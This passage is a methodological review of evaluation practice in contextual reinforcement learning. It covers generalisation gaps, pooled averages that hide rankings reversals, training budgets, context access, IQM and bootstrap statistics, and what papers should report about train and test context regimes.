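### When the generalisation gap is zero

The generalisation gap, or training return minus test return, can be zero for a useless policy, such as the earlier one that drops the pole after 20 steps in every context. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a policy that acts at random. The optimality gap helps to explain why. Write $R^*$ for the average of the best achievable returns in a set of contexts. An agent's average return is $R^*$ minus its optimality gap, so

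$$\text{GenGap} = \left(R^*_{\text{train}} - R^*_{\text{test}}\right) + \left(\text{OG}_{\text{test}} - \text{OG}_{\text{train}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two sets of contexts, and the second is the extra shortfall on the test set. In the opening example, the gap of 100 came entirely from the first bracket in one case and entirely from the second in the other. A random policy has a large shortfall on both sets, and the two shortfalls cancel in the second bracket.

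A method can also shrink the gap by making the agent worse in training. If an agent scores 900 in training and 700 in testing, a method that lowers only the training score, to 800, halves the gap without improving the agent. Kirk and colleagues see some value in such a method because someone may later combine it with another that raises the training score, provided the two don't interfere.

They consider the gap a useful supplement to the test return when algorithms have very similar test returns, or when a user cares more about avoiding surprises than about the highest expected return. For example, if algorithm A scores 900 in training and 700 in testing, while B scores 650 and 640, some users may prefer B in a new setting because its performance is less likely to differ from what they saw during training. However, a small gap is reassuring only for settings that resemble the test. If B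 was tested under slightly stronger gravity, its gap of 10 is little help in predicting how it would perform under doubled gravity.

Calculating the generalisation gap also requires a score on the training contexts. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* reports one for each agent. Prasanna and colleagues report interpolation scores instead, so the drop from interpolation to extrapolation in their results is not a generalisation gap in the survey's sense. It leaves out any drop in score between the training contexts and new contexts in the same range.

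### Averages that hide reversals

On Walker with numerical observations and two varying factors, the cRSSM scored highest in interpolation, but in extrapolation it scored lower than the agent without access to the context. A developer who had only the interpolation scores would pick the agent that performs worse under unfamiliar physics.

Averaging over experiments hides this reversal. In the single-factor tests, the cRSSM led in extrapolation both times:

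| Factors varying | cRSSM | Agent without context |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.806 | 0.764 |
| Motor strength | 0.674 | 0.571 |
| Both | 0.677 | 0.764 |
| Simple average | 0.719 | 0.700 |

The cRSSM is ahead on average, although it lost the only test with both factors out of range. Prasanna and colleagues also pool the two tasks in their main comparison, where the cRSSM is significantly ahead with numerical observations. They conclude that it ranks first on Walker with such observations, though their detailed table includes the test it lost.

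Pooling scores over regimes has a similar effect. One table in the 2026 paper on shared hypernetworks averages training contexts, interpolation and extrapolation into one score per agent. On tasks where one policy can serve all contexts, the paper's method averages 0.76 but scores 0.59 on extrapolation alone. Contexts inside the training range make up two thirds of the average. The paper reports the three scores separately elsewhere.

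Which agent does better can also change within a single regime. In Benjamins and colleagues' Pendulum tests, access to the context made no meaningful difference to average performance, but the agents with access did better in some unseen contexts and the agent without it did far better in others.

The obvious remedy is to report results in more detail. Kirk and colleagues suggest plotting each method's scores on several test sets as a radar chart, with one axis per type of generalisation, but acknowledge that few environments offer enough control over the context to build such test sets. Benjamins and colleagues plot the share of episodes below each level of return, which shows whether an average comes from consistently middling episodes or from a mix of successes and failures.

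Splitting results by four agents, three regimes, two tasks and two kinds of observation means some reversals will appear by chance. A reversal deserves attention if it is large or appears in several experiments. The extrapolation result on Walker is fairly large, at 0.087, but it comes from one combination of factors and reverses with either more or less training.

### Training steps and observations

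Prasanna and colleagues also tested the Walker agents after 100,000 steps, a fifth of the full training. The table shows the results when both factors vary.

| Observations and steps | Agent | Interpolation | Mixed | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, 100,000 | without context | 0.722 | 0.521 | 0.401 |
| Numerical, 100,000 | cRSSM | 0.884 | 0.632 | 0.447 |
| Numerical, 500,000 | without context | 0.966 | 0.843 | 0.764 |
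| Numerical, 500,000 | cRSSM | 0.982 | 0.820 | 0.677 |
| Images, 100,000 | without context | 0.649 | 0.469 | 0.396 |
| Images, 100,000 | cRSSM | 0.606 | 0.423 | 0.333 |
| Images, 500,000 | without context | 0.952 | 0.772 | 0.666 |
| Images, 500,000 | cRSSM | 0.988 | 0.843 | 0.691 |

With numerical observations, the cRSSM led in all three regimes after 100,000 steps but only in interpolation after 500,000. With images, the agent without context led in all three regimes after 100,000 steps, and the cRSSM led in all three after 500,000. Two papers could therefore report correct results, one after 100,000 steps and the other after 500,000, and reach opposite conclusions about whether context helps in extrapolation.

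Comparing scores across training budgets is also risky. Prasanna and colleagues trained a separate set of experts for 100,000 steps. If they scaled the early results by these weaker experts, the scores of 0.884 after 100,000 steps and 0.982 after 500,000 are not on the same scale, and the true improvement is larger than it looks.

Plotting the score in each regime against training steps would show such crossings. The right training budget would still depend on how much training a developer can run.

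### What counts as access to the context

Papers often divide agents into those that receive the context and those that don't, but this doesn't specify which context values an agent receives. Benjamins and colleagues tested two agents on Walker with varying viscosity. One received every context value, including those that never changed, and the other received only the viscosity. Only the second learned to handle the task without a large drop in performance during testing. Across their environments, neither choice was consistently better.

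The same question arises in their cart experiment with varying pole lengths and action intervals. Following the survey's protocols, they trained agents for 100,000 steps on contexts that formed a rectangle, two crossing bands or two crossing lines. For each shape they drew 1,000 training and 1,000 test contexts, and ran ten seeds with five test episodes per context.

After training on the rectangle, agents with and without context did fairly well inside the range and in fairly large areas beyond it, and the agent with context reached further. That agent also handled more of the long intervals, and this advantage was greatest after training on the two lines. Benjamins and colleagues found this counterintuitive because they expected a larger training region to produce better extrapolation. One possible reason is that the same 1,000 contexts cover two lines much more densely than a rectangle.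 Another is that on the lines every unusual interval comes with an ordinary pole, so the agent can practise long intervals without also managing an extreme pole.

According to the text, the agent with context received pole length and gravity, but this experiment held gravity constant and varied pole length and the interval. If the text is correct, the agent succeeded at long intervals without receiving the interval as an input. If the text is wrong and the agent received both varying values, its success has to be interpreted differently.

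When they varied the interval together with gravity, the results were similar but weaker. When they varied gravity and pole length, the agent without context did much better. The value of context thus differed across three pairs of factors on one simple task, so a paper that tests only one pair can't support a general claim about it.

Scores also depend on the value at which a factor is held fixed. Prasanna and colleagues list the default motor strength on Walker as 0.5, the bottom of the training range, while Röder and colleagues list it as 1.0. The 0.5 may be a misprint, because it is also the default pole length in the cart task. If it is correct, Prasanna and colleagues used a much weaker walker than Röder and colleagues in tests where only gravity varies.

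### How many training contexts

The 2024 and 2025 studies trained on 100 contexts and the 2026 study on 20, so the same label covers quite different amounts of training variety. Kirk and colleagues recommend measuring context efficiency, or how performance grows with the number of training contexts. They also want to know how best to balance collecting more steps against collecting more contexts, given the resources each requires. A developer who can obtain only a few environments needs a method that performs well with few training contexts, and a score at 100 contexts doesn't show which method does.

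The drawback of measuring context efficiency is that it requires repeated training. Röder and colleagues' main study took 600 training runs: five agents, two tasks, two kinds of observation, three choices of varying factors and ten seeds. They estimate that running these one after another would take about 24,000 hours on a graphics processor. Repeating the study with four different numbers of training contexts would take roughly 96,000 hours. Kirk and colleagues note how much computation this requires and call for less demanding ways to measure context efficiency, but don't propose one.

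### Choosing settings by their test results

A test score overstates generalisation if the researcher used it to choose the agent. For example, if five versions of a method are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will make the method look better than it is.

Röder and colleagues' work shows how the choice of versions can introduce this. Their method has four versions, because the inferred context can enter Dreamer at one point or several, and training can include or omit the extra objective. They focus on the two versions with a single entry point because these consistently performed well. Of these, the one with the extra objective did better on Ball-in-Cup, and the one without it did better in most tests on Walker. They use the better one for each task when they estimate the probability of beating other agents. On Quadruped, their best score, 0.389, came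 from the version with several entry points and the extra objective, while the version that had done best on Walker scored 0.326.

They report these differences and give a plausible explanation for the first two tasks. But a developer with a new robot wouldn't know in advance which version to use, and would on average do worse than someone who chose after seeing the test results. A fair estimate of that developer's performance is the score of one version chosen before testing.

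Some studies limit the problem by using default settings instead of tuning. Prasanna and colleagues kept Dreamer's defaults throughout, and the 2026 paper uses standard settings for its underlying learning algorithm. This prevents researchers from fitting those settings to the test, but it can still favour a method that the defaults happen to suit. The new parts of a method also have no defaults, so researchers still have to choose values for them.

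Researchers usually select an agent using validation contexts, but it isn't obvious where to put these when the test is extrapolation. If they lie inside the training range, the choice depends on interpolation scores, which would have led to the wrong agent on Walker. If they lie outside it, the choice uses information about unfamiliar conditions. A reasonable compromise is to validate just outside the training range and test further out. With training gravity up to 14.7, a researcher could validate at 15 to 16 and test at 17 to 19.6. The score then measures extrapolation beyond both the training and validation ranges, and the paper should say so.

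### Interquartile means, intervals and probabilities

Studies with nearly identical setups can still rank agents differently. On Walker with numerical observations, Prasanna and colleagues found that Dreamer without context beat the cRSSM in the mixed regime, by 0.843 to 0.820. Röder and colleagues compared the same two agents on the same task, with the same ranges, 100 training contexts, 500,000 steps and ten seeds, and found the opposite order. The cRSSM came first with 0.872, ahead of DALI, which was 1.1% to 1.8% ahead of Dreamer. The two studies used different seeds and sampled contexts, and a lead of about 0.02 is small enough for chance to explain it.

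To deal with this kind of chance variation, both papers use statistics that Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021).

The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of the scores. One very low-scoring run hardly affects it, which is useful because training sometimes fails completely, as it did in some of Benjamins and colleagues' runs on Pendulum.

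Because the IQM discards the lowest quarter of scores, it can also hide failures. If a quarter of all scores are 0 and the rest are 1, the IQM is 1. The perfect scores on the cart could therefore hide complete failure in up to a quarter of cases. For a robot that must not fall, the discarded failures may matter most, so a paper should also report the worst results.

The second statistic is a bootstrap confidence interval, which estimates how much the IQM would change if the researchers repeated the experiment with other seeds. They draw ten runs at random from the ten actual runs, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the IQM. They repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The stratified version draws separately within each task or context, so that each keeps its weight.

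If the procedure resamples only the runs, the interval leaves out the random variation from drawing the test contexts. Suppose an agent's score varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average over 20 random contexts then has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.07$ from the draw of contexts alone, which is larger than many differences between agents. Agents tested in the same contexts share much of this error, but agents from different papers don't.

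The third is the probability of improvement, the chance that a randomly chosen run of one algorithm beats a randomly chosen run of another. This probability can be moderate even when the percentage gain is large. In extrapolation on Ball-in-Cup, DALI's IQM was 87.9% higher than Dreamer's with numerical observations and 96.4% higher with images. Röder and colleagues describe the corresponding probabilities of improvement, which were above 0.6, as moderate. At 0.6, Dreamer would still win about 40 of every 100 comparisons between runs.

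This statistic ignores the size of the difference. If one algorithm scores 0.5 in all three of its runs and another scores 0.4, 0.4 and 1, the first wins six of the nine possible pairings, although the second has the higher mean. Researchers therefore need to report the scores as well as the statistic.

None of these statistics corrects for an unsuitable expert, choices made on the test contexts, or pooled regimes. Even precise scores can therefore measure different things in different papers.

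### Reporting in recent papers

The table compares the two studies from 2025 and 2026 with the 2024 study whose set-up the first of them adopted.

| | Prasanna and colleagues (2024) | Röder and colleagues (2025) | *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training contexts | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Test regimes | interpolation, mixed, extrapolation | interpolation, mixed, extrapolation | interpolation, extrapolation |
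| Separate score on training contexts | no | no | yes |
| Observations | numerical and images | numerical and images | numerical |
| Scale of the scores | random to expert, by context | not given with the metrics | fixed limits for each task |
| Seeds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Main statistic | IQM with bootstrap intervals | IQM with bootstrap intervals | IQM with confidence intervals |
| Pooled in the main extrapolation score | two tasks, one and two varying factors | one and two varying factors | 14 tasks, mixed contexts and full extrapolation |

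All three papers meet a good statistical standard, with ten seeds and an interval around each main score. They differ more in what the score measures. The scale alone can change a score considerably. Suppose an agent earns 380 in a test context where a random policy earns 20 and an expert earns 400. It scores 0.95 on a scale from the random return to the expert return, but 0.76 on a scale with fixed task limits of 0 and 500. Fixed limits don't adjust for contexts with a lower achievable return, so part of the fall in extrapolation scores in the 2026 paper may reflect harder contexts. Comparisons between agents within that paper are safer than comparisons with other papers because its agents all face the same contexts.

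### The minimum for an interpretable label

To interpret a regime label, a reader must be able to reconstruct where the test contexts lay relative to the training contexts. The paper therefore has to state:

- the training and test values of every factor that varied, and the fixed values of the other factors that affect the task
- the shape of the training region and the number of contexts drawn from it
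- the rule that assigns each test context to a regime, and how many factors were out of range in each test set
- whether a score pools agents that trained with different factors varying

To compare scores across papers, readers need to know what each regime label means, how many training steps the agent had, exactly what inputs it received, and on which contexts the researchers chose their settings. Papers should also report the unscaled returns alongside any scaled score, together with the expert and random returns or the fixed limits used for scaling.

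Most of this would fit in a data file with one row for each run and test context, listing the context's values and the return. Other researchers could then regroup the results under their own definitions. They could split a mixed score by the factor that was out of range, for example, or relabel contexts from "interpolation" to "mixed" if a paper used the looser definition. They would still have no results for regions nobody tested, such as the mixed contexts in the 2026 version of Ball-in-Cup.
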